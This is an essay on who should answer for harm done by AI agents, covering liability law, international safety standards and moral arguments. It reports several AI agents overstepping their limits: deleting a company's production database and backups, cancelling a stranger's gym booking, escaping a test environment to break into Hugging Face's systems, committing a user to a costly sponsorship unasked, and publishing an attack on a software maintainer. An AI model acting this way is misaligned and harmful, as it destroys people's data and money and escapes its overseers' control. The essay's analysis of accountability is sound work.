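# Corporate responsibility for AI safety: should developers be held to account for following global standards?

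## The companies involved and the ways to hold them to account

Corporate responsibility for AI safety concerns what the companies that make and sell artificial intelligence (AI) owe to the people it may harm. People disagree about which precautions a company has to take, who checks that it takes them, and who pays when something goes wrong anyway. These disputes are hard to settle partly because an AI product usually passes through several firms before it does damage.

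An incident in April 2026 involved most of those firms. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the programming tool Cursor to run an AI agent, a program that works through a task without waiting for a person to approve each step. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's list of AI incidents, reports that the agent misread a routine task and deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on, in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, let the same command wipe the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Much of this rests on a post by PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane,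 who had reason to spread the blame. Other reports say the company later got its data back.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

In this case, Anthropic is the developer because it trained the model and decided how to release it. Cursor is the deployer because it used the model in its own product. PocketOS could also count as a deployer, since it set the agent to work in its business, but here it is simpler to call it the user, the company that gave the agent its task. Railway is the cloud host and owns the service that stored the data. In other cases, the host runs the model itself. The car-rental firms are third parties because they were harmed by an AI system they had not built, bought or used.

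Each company controls something different. In a set of lecture slides, Giessler (2026) presents a scheme in which a developer sets a model's values, abilities and hard limits through training, a deployer gives it standing instructions, and a user directs the particular task. Anthropic could learn a good deal from its tests about how often its model acts recklessly, but nothing about PocketOS's database. Cursor knew which tools it was giving the agent and could have made it ask before any deletion. PocketOS knew which data mattered and decided what the agent could reach. Railway would have seen only the command, not what anyone had asked for, but it had decided how much one command could destroy. The rental firms controlled only their choice of supplier.

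Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom divide the precautions in much the same way. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), gives developers most of the advice on design, such as building in points where a human must approve. Advice on narrow permissions, gradual rollout and constant monitoring goes mainly to vendors and operators. The agencies also warn that the cause of an agent's action can be hard to trace, because agents pass subtasks to other agents, logs are fragmentary, and the same prompt may produce different actions. This makes it harder to prove which company was at fault.

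### Promises, lawsuits and rules

Three mechanisms can put pressure on these companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and a court usually decides whether a company is liable after the harm has happened. Regulation sets legal rules in advance, which an authority enforces.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What the company loses |
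|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company reaches a point at which it promised to act | The company itself, under pressure from staff, customers, investors and the press | Reputation, perhaps business |
| Liability | Someone suffers harm and sues | The claimant, through a court | Damages or a settlement, and legal costs |
| Regulation | The company breaks a rule, whether or not anyone suffers harm | A public authority | Fines, or permission to operate where the law requires a licence |

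The most elaborate voluntary commitments are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when they reach set levels. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review backed by some 30 governments. The report found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The frameworks concentrate on very large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a rental company's lost database would probably fall well below their thresholds. A promise may still have legal consequences. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a newspaper guide to the legal questions, notes that US authorities have taken action against companies for allegedly misdescribing their security safeguards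 before a breach.

Liability has a wider reach than regulation because nobody has to foresee the exact accident and write a rule for it. But it is slow. A claim can take years to reach judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which analyzes the branch of US law under which injured people sue for compensation. The threat of damages is also weaker for the very largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. For these reasons the paper favors regulation if only one can be chosen, but it supports having liability as well because regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence.

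Regulation has the advantage that an authority can act before anyone is harmed. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of millions of euros or a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, SBS News reports. But fines go into public funds, so PocketOS would receive none of the money. A regulator also needs a rule that covers the harm in question. The duties the EU has begun to enforce include telling people when they are dealing with an AI and labelling the content it generates, and neither has much to do with a deleted database.

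### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

If PocketOS went to court, a good deal would depend on which rule of liability the judge applied.

A company is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. In US law, everyone owes this care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. To win against Anthropic, PocketOS would have to show that a careful developer would have trained, tested or released the model differently, that an accident of this kind was foreseeable, and that the missing precaution caused the loss. It would argue that Cursor was careless to let an agent run an irreversible command without asking, and that Railway was careless to keep backups where one command could reach them. All three could reply that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and many courts would reduce the award if they agreed. The rental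 firms would face a further obstacle, because judges are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses such as missed bookings.

Foreseeability may be the hardest of these points. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Van der Merwe and colleagues still think it plausible that the developer would be liable, since it could arguably have foreseen the possibility. As more incidents like this become public, it gets harder for developers to argue that they could not have foreseen the next one.

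Strict liability is liability for harm even if the defendant took all reasonable care. US courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Under that rule, PocketOS would not need to argue about testing and would mainly have to prove that the model caused its loss. But a court would be unlikely to apply the rule, because courts seldom add to the list of dangerous activities and usually decline to hold a maker strictly liable under this rule once the dangerous thing has left its control. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo expects judges not to impose strict liability on AI makers as long as they see AI as socially useful. Judges therefore seem unlikely to impose it on the maker of a coding assistant that many businesses use every day.

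Product liability is a maker's liability for harm that a defective product does. People often describe it as strict, but it is really a mixture, stricter in some US states and closer to negligence in others. The Lyon Firm's *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*, a page by a law firm that represents claimants, sets out how the usual kinds of defect would apply to agents:

- A design defect means that the system was fundamentally unsafe for what it had authority to do. PocketOS could allege this of an agent able to destroy data without confirmation.
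- A manufacturing defect means that the version in use departed from the intended design. This fits the case badly, as nothing suggests that PocketOS had a faulty copy.
- Failure to warn means that the developer did not disclose when the agent was likely to go wrong. The question would be what Anthropic had told Cursor, and what either had told PocketOS.

All of this assumes that an AI model counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. An EU directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software.

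Lawyers disagree about whom a victim should sue. The Lyon Firm considers the deployer often easier to sue, especially for third parties who never dealt with the developer. The experts the Independent Tribune cites thought the most obvious target was the company that created the agent. A claimant can sue several companies over one incident, and those companies can then sue each other, much as a shop that has to compensate a customer for faulty goods may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

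### Paying, preventing and taking the blame

People who argue about responsibility for AI often confuse who should pay the victim, who should prevent the harm and who deserves blame. These can be different companies. Railway had no part in the agent's mistake, but it could perhaps have prevented the worst of PocketOS's loss most cheaply, by keeping the backups out of reach. Strict liability makes a company pay without a finding that it did anything wrong. A reckless user may deserve most of the blame but have no money.

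A smaller incident in Australia led to disagreement over who was to blame. A man asked his agent, the open-source program OpenClaw running on Claude, to get him into a popular gym class. The agent cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list and then could not restore it, because the booking software checked a user's authority to make a reservation but not to cancel one. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* collects the reactions. The security researcher Florian Roth thought the user had brought the trouble on himself by asking to jump the queue, though the first cancellation reportedly came before he asked. The journalist Graham Barlow blamed the booking system.

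On the question of who would have to pay, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney named the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the booking system as possible defendants, and called the question unknown territory in Australia. The agent itself cannot be sued because software is not a legal person.

Prevention was the easier issue, because the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) could give advice on it without deciding who was at fault. In a notice about the case, it advised users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do, and software makers to scan their products for flaws and check users' identities properly.

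Blame for harm caused by an AI agent also weakens when several parties share it. Giessler, drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, describes a user who wanted the goal but not the harm, an operator who set up the agent but not the particular act, and a developer who built the system but not this behaviour. Each is partly responsible, but none enough for it to matter. A court or legislature can divide payment for the harm more firmly than blame.

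It can, for example, give the developer primary rather than sole responsibility. The developer would then bear the largest share, or be the first asked to pay, but others would still be responsible for their part. Cursor and Railway would have less reason to take the precautions that only they can take if Anthropic were solely responsible for what happened at PocketOS. The law professor Anat Lior, also speaking to Axios, places responsibility first on frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) in many cases, but would let hosts and deployers bear a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

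Rules for dividing liability differ in who bears the risk that one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose a court puts a loss at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the host. Under proportional fault, each company pays only its own share, so if the deployer is bankrupt, the victim goes without $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which must then try to recover $400,000 from the other two. Srinivasan (2026), writing about accidents involving agents from several developers working together, offers legislators both rules and a third option, which is to presume that the developer of the agent directing the others bears primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise.

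### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now act in other people's systems, sometimes when nobody has deployed them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

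The US administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best assured if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The same article includes a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human, and that possibly no one would be liable under current law. Members of Congress have drafted bills to close that gap, which Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers widest for model developers. Europe has also had a gap since a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for a law to fill it.

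The evidence on what would work is very uneven. International standards give some idea of what a careful company does, and auditors can check whether companies keep their own promises. Economic models predict how a firm would respond to liability or regulation, and the history of other industries shows how real firms did respond. Court cases and legislation show how far existing law reaches, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a difficult case for it. Jury experiments and opinion surveys show whom ordinary people hold responsible. But whether developers should carry the main burden is partly a moral question, and data on incentives can't answer that part.

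## International standards: what they ask and what follows from a breach

No single global standard for AI safety exists, so a developer that wants to follow one has to choose. Since 2023, governments, companies and standards bodies have produced five texts that could plausibly serve as that standard. Signing up to any of them is voluntary, but they differ considerably in what a company risks if it signs up and then fails to comply.

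| Text | Date | Who wrote or issued it | Which companies joined | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | The G7 governments | The first round of reporting produced 25 reports; more than 50 organisations have pledged to report under the 2026 version | Removal from an OECD web page |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Experts from national standards bodies | Nobody signs; a company can pay an outside auditor to certify it | Loss of the certificate |
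| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | The companies, together with the UK and South Korean governments | 16 at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu | None |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Independent experts working for the European Commission | 21, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter and Meta none | The company must prove in some other way that it obeys the AI Act |
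| Paris declaration | November 2026 | Governments and companies at a meeting in Paris | Nine or ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta | None |

### What companies promise

The broadest of these texts is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which seven large democracies agreed to under Japan's presidency. Its eleven actions range from cybersecurity to building AI that helps with climate change, and some are concrete enough to check. Under the code, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They should also test models in secure environments, before release and at several other points, for dangers such as models copying themselves.

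Much of the rest is less strict. It asks companies to take "appropriate" measures, label AI-generated content where technically feasible, and do everything in proportion to the risk. A company accused of falling short can nearly always reply that it judged the risk to be smaller. The G7 governments gave themselves similar leeway, since each may implement the actions in its own way.

The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the code, in which organisations answer a questionnaire every year and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, and a listing does not certify that the organisation follows the code. The OECD can delist an organisation whose conduct departs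 from its report, but somebody outside would presumably have to notice the discrepancy first.

Joining is easy, so the membership is mixed. When the OECD (2026) launched the new version in May, the organisations it listed included Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, although both had pledged to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, a news item from a civil-society project. They can still report, because the OECD accepts submissions all year.

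ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how a company organises its work on AI. To earn a certificate, a company needs a policy on AI, a procedure for assessing the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and regular internal audits. An auditor can check these requirements, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A certified company could therefore release a model that another certified company would have held back.

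In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep a risk below the threshold.

This is the strongest promise in the five texts, but the company itself sets the threshold, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed it. The signatories also said that their approach might change as the science developed, and that they would explain any change publicly. A developer could therefore raise its threshold a week before a release, publish its reasons, and argue that it had kept its word.

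The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. A provider that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but more work to do to prove that it meets them. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all makers of general-purpose models, who fill in a standard form documenting each model and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety chapter, on managing "systemic" risks, applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a far more exact test than any in the Hiroshima or Seoul texts.

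Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself. But it would leave a signatory without its proof of compliance, and breaking the Act can cost a provider 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

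The newest texts date from the autumn of 2026. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call is a request to companies and governments, and no company signed it.

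Companies did sign the declaration that followed in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to have ways of shutting down the models under their control, even during training and internal use. Its most ambitious clause is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities".

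That clause is as close as any international text comes to holding developers to a global standard, but it leaves national authorities to decide which standards apply. Where those authorities have recognised none, developers have nothing to comply with. The sentence also begins with "we", meaning governments and companies together, so it is unclear who must ensure compliance.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. Its membership was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies.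 The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the urgent priorities.

These documents don't show what companies actually do. A developer that signed none of them could test its systems more carefully than one that signed them all. Evidence of a company's conduct has to come from audits, incident reports or internal papers disclosed in a lawsuit.

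### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A standard with no penalty of its own can still matter in court. In a negligence case, a judge or jury must decide what a careful developer would have done, and a written standard can help them do so. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to meet an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, even when no law required the company to meet them. If most of an industry follows a standard, a claimant can cite it against a company that never agreed to it.

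A company that follows its industry's usual practice can still be held responsible for harm. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Tugboats were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tugs did without radios, but the court held the owner responsible anyway because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Courts treat usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they decide for themselves what reasonable care requires.

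PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in April, could use both rules if it sued Anthropic. The Seoul commitments would hardly help, since they cover only severe risks. The Hiroshima code is more promising. It lists the effects of tool use among the dangers to test for, though under health and safety. Developers who follow it also publish the uses for which a model is unsuitable. PocketOS could therefore ask whether Anthropic had tested how readily the model deleted data without permission, and whether it had published what it found. If Anthropic had done as much as its competitors, PocketOS could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the whole industry does too little. It would then need to identify a precaution whose burden was small compared with the risk it reduced.

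*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) builds on the tugboat case to argue that voluntary commitments are enforceable, because they help to define the duty of care that negligence law imposes. Its main example is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's advice on generative AI suggests that developers draw up a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

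Kierans and colleagues conclude that many AI companies already appear to be in breach of at least one duty of care. They argue that a court would probably regard NIST's advice as reasonable, because NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for being even-handed. The leading developers have said in public that their technology could be catastrophic, so they can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. They also promised the White House in 2023 that they would work towards shared standards. Many of them nevertheless seemed to have no plan for halting, and under *The T.J. Hooper*, it would not help them that their competitors had none either.

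The general point seems right, but the example only weakly supports it. NIST lets each organisation apply its framework as best suits its own needs, so a suggestion in it is a poor basis for saying that everyone had to act on it. In their promise to the White House, companies mentioned the framework only as one example of a forum through which they could develop and adopt shared standards, which falls short of promising to follow NIST's advice. A claimant would also have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm, which it almost certainly did not in a case like that of PocketOS. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models, so nobody knows how a court would receive the argument.

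The Seoul commitments would support the argument better. Sixteen companies promised, in their own names, to have explicit processes for a model that reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not to build or release it. If one of them released such a model without any process and someone was hurt, the company would find it hard to argue that a careful developer did not need one, because it had promised to have one. The claimant would have difficulty proving that the model had crossed a threshold the company itself had defined.

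If a court may hold a company's promises against it, the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer promises, or none. Phrases like "as appropriate" may come partly from such advice. Making no promises gives a company only limited protection, though, because a court can consult the standards that other developers follow.

The points above mainly concern American law, though Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many of them to apply in other common-law countries, such as Britain and Canada. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have defined the duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law, so it is less clear that a purely voluntary standard would have counted.

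### Should there be one standard for everyone?

The most practical argument for a single standard is that if every developer had to run the same tests, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for running them. Without such a standard, a developer that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can be contagious, because they weaken the incentive for others to be careful.

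This only works if the standard also covers the signatories' rivals. The Seoul commitments did fairly well. Their original signatories included most of the large American developers and one from China, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. The Paris declaration did worse. A strict standard that did not cover Google, Meta or any Chinese developer could put the signatories at a disadvantage and leave much of the risk unchanged. Negligence law narrows this gap a little, for companies that American claimants can sue.

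A second argument is that AI crosses borders easily. A developer in California may sell a model to a software firm in Germany whose agent damages the records of a hospital in Kenya. Under national rules, one country's courts could find that the developer had been careful enough while another's found it careless. The signatories in Paris agreed that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, both to protect victims and to give AI companies legal certainty. A common standard would settle what care the hospital could expect, but not which court could hear its claim or how it would collect money from a company on another continent.

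Common standards would also make test results comparable. Each developer now chooses many of its own tests and reports them in its own way, so an outsider can't easily tell which model is riskier. The Paris signatories promised to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive material, and to create a public repository for them. This may be the least controversial part of the case for common standards, since it requires agreement on how to measure a risk but not on how much of it to accept.

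The most common objection is that standards lag behind the technology. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fell into a grey area of European law because it began in a test, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) attributes this point to a New York Times investigation, which also found that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. Four months after the intrusion, the Paris declaration explicitly included training and internal use.

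Yet the Hiroshima code, the oldest of the five texts, already dealt with the problem, having recommended testing in secure environments since 2023. Its wording was general enough to cover an accident that nobody had described, whereas the AI Act had set a precise boundary in an unfortunate place. General wording lasts longer, but it is harder to enforce. One answer is to agree the general duties internationally and let a technical body revise the details often. The G7 (2023) leaders promised to keep the Hiroshima code under review, and the institution that the Finnish president and others proposed in September could do the same for a wider group of countries. An international body would still have to work faster than such bodies usually do.

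Critics also object that companies help to write the rules they will have to follow. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. Independent experts drafted the EU code, but the industry could take part in the process. Developers probably have to be involved in writing any useful standard, because they know far more about their models than any government does. But they may agree on whatever they were already doing. *The T.J. Hooper* is a partial remedy, because the tug owners could not have escaped liability by agreeing beforehand that radios were unnecessary, but it only helps once someone has suffered harm and sued.

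States also disagree about international regulation. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, while the US government opposes international regulation because it fears for innovation, and President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Governments that disagree this much are unlikely to settle on how much risk is acceptable. If they did, the agreement might be so weak that the stricter countries would regret signing it.

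A common minimum standard would answer part of this objection. Countries could agree that developers must test models before release, report serious incidents and be able to shut a model down, and each country could demand more. Most of these duties already appear in some form in several of the five texts, which suggests that countries could agree on them. A full global code that also set the acceptable level of risk looks much harder to achieve, and the case for it is currently weaker.

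A company may treat even a good minimum standard as all it has to do. It may meet every requirement, file the paperwork and stop thinking about safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures existed alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They want developers to record how they weighed the risks, including those no checklist covers, and to set up independent safety boards that can stop a project.

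How serious this danger is depends largely on what legal protection a company gets for complying. American courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer that met every rule could still lose a negligence case over a danger it should have noticed. A legislature can change that with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A developer with complete protection would have little financial reason to fix a danger that the standard does not cover. Kierans and colleagues propose a milder protection, a federal certificate that would cap a developer's liability. The developer would still pay for harm up to the cap, so a higher cap would give it more reason to keep looking for dangers.

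## Moral arguments over who should answer for AI harm

A legislature that caps a developer's liability must first decide how much of the harm the developer should answer for. Economists would ask which rule prevents the most harm at the least cost. The moral question is what the people involved owe each other, and the answer can differ depending on whether we ask who should pay for the harm, who should prevent it or who is to blame. Several of the arguments look stronger than they are because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, writers often confuse responsibility with the legal duty to pay.

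*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two incidents from early 2026 that are useful for testing these arguments. In the first, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. In the second, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom and had not read the post.

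### Control and knowledge

The argument from control is that whoever does most to shape a thing's behaviour should answer for most of the harm it causes, and that developers do most to shape how AI models behave.

The claim about developers is true of a model's general tendencies, because the developer chose the training data and decided what to reward, while a deployer can only adjust the result. The claim is less true of any particular act, since nobody at the developer chose, for example, to sponsor an event in Davos.

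In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) uses a candle to illustrate the usual rule for machines. If the owner burns down the house while using the candle properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Through instructions for use, even unwritten ones, the owner learns what to expect and so takes over control from the maker. An AI agent has no complete instructions, because its developer cannot list everything it might do. This suggests that control never passes fully to the owner, and that the developer keeps some responsibility that a candle maker would not.

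A developer's control over its AI model mainly supports a duty to prevent harm, because only the developer can correct a recurring fault in every copy of the model at once. That control supports blaming the developer for harm only if it could reasonably have done better.

People readily blame someone who knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. Developers often know the risks best, because they test their models and hear about failures from many customers. But deployers know the setting in which a model is used. A hospital, for example, knows that patients use its chatbot at night, when no nurse is checking the answers, while the developer may not know that the customer is a hospital. General-purpose models also have uses that no developer could foresee.

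One reply, from the law professor Anat Lior, is that failures of this sort are foreseeable as a class, even if the individual failure is not. For example, the developer of an agent that can spend money should expect it to overspend sometimes. Yao discusses this argument and accepts that it gives the developer some duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the fault among several parties. That objection seems right, and it leaves the hospital with a real share of the fault. Still, the developer chose to sell a model for almost any purpose, so it can't treat the variety of uses as bad luck.

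Tying blame to knowledge also gives developers a reason to test less, because they can then be blamed for less. Their duty therefore has to include making a reasonable effort to find out about risks.

### Profit and consent

Another argument is that those who profit from a risky activity should also bear its losses. This is a reason to make them pay, but not to blame them, because making a profit is not wrong in itself. It also doesn't single out the developer, since a company that replaces its support staff with an AI agent may save far more than the developer earns in fees. Taken literally, the principle would excuse a developer that loses money or gives its model away. A better version would apply to anyone who runs the activity for their own purposes, whether or not they profit, but that includes deployers and many users.

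The argument from consent starts from the fact that the victim, the software maintainer, never agreed to deal with the agent. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent, the developer wronged the maintainer by releasing the model.

Few people think it is always wrong to endanger others without their consent, since that would rule out driving, which puts pedestrians at risk. A weaker, more plausible principle is that if an activity is useful enough to allow without the consent of those it endangers, the people who do it should at least compensate anyone they injure. This is the main moral case for strict liability, under which a developer could owe money for harm caused by a release even if the release was reasonable.

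Sometimes it may be fairer for the public to pay for AI harm. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. It will sometimes give a healthy person a false alarm, but society accepts this risk because the program does more good than harm. The patients who bear the risk also stand to benefit. The maintainer, however, got nothing from the coding agent, so there is less reason for the public to pay for the agent's operator.

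Consent helps to distinguish between victims, since Heyneman accepted some risk by using an agent and the maintainer accepted none. It is less useful for distinguishing between companies, because the operator who deployed the coding agent imposed the risk as surely as the developer did. Justifying why the developer should pay more therefore requires a further argument, such as one based on control.

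### The user's choice and the state's duty

If someone stabs a neighbour with a kitchen knife, hardly anyone blames the maker of the knife, because an adult freely chose to do harm with it. Developers can make the same argument about much of the harm people do with AI.

This argument works well when a person decides whether to act on what the AI produces. In another of Yao's cases, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They could have looked the decisions up before filing, so most of the blame is theirs. But the user of an agent often chooses only the goal, as when Heyneman chose Davos and the agent chose the sponsorship. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the payment was part of a plan Heyneman shared with the agent or something the agent never put to him. If the agent never did, the developer can hardly rely on Heyneman's free choice as a defence.

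A developer still has some duties even when people deliberately misuse its model. If it knows that fraudsters are using the model to imitate people's relatives on the phone, and it could easily stop most of them, it should do so, even though the fraudsters are guilty. One party can deserve more blame without another deserving less. A user's free choice can therefore shift much of the blame to the user, and often the duty to pay compensation, while leaving the developer's duty to prevent harm largely intact.

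Developers can also blame governments, which have a duty to protect their citizens and could have banned a dangerous product. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List includes regulators among those who may share responsibility for an AI system's actions, because they authorise its use. But developers remain responsible for their part, just as a restaurant that poisons its customers can't excuse itself by blaming the inspector who missed its dirty kitchen. A government's failure is a better reason to set up a public fund for victims whom no company can pay than to excuse the developer.

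### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. One of his examples is an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer's learning program was sound, but the lift had since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

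Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. In his example of a lift, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had that control, so he thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He calls this a responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic.

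The argument's weak point is its inference that a maker who could not predict a machine's act is not responsible for it. List denies that unpredictability alone absolves anyone. A company that sells a machine it can't fully predict still has full control over the decision to sell it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without proper warnings.

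Another footnote dismisses statistics because a good record across all lifts doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. But a company needs statistics to decide whether to sell its product. If a developer finds that its agent exceeds its instructions in one task out of 500, it can decide whether that rate is low enough, even though it can't predict what will happen to Heyneman. If the developer freezes the model before release, it is also better placed than the lift maker, because it can test the version it sells.

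A smaller responsibility gap may remain. List adapts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, in which a gap arises when something that cannot be responsible commits an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did the same would have been responsible. The attack on the maintainer may fit this definition, because a human author would deserve blame for malice, whereas the operator, and perhaps the developer, was at most careless. Their combined blame may be less than the act seems to deserve.

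The maintainer could still receive compensation even if no one is to blame. Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together, and so concludes that a maker without control should neither take the blame nor pay. Strict liability separates the two, since it can require a maker to pay without being at fault. Matthias also mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

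In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and AI contributions are often impossible to separate. In many of these cases, they would stop trying to trace fault and instead use strict or no-fault schemes that apply to whole companies. Yao is more hopeful that courts can use the log of an interaction to find where an agent left its assigned task. A log would probably show whether Heyneman had approved the sponsorship. It might not show why the model agreed to it, so it would be less useful for proving that the developer had been careless.

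### Many hands

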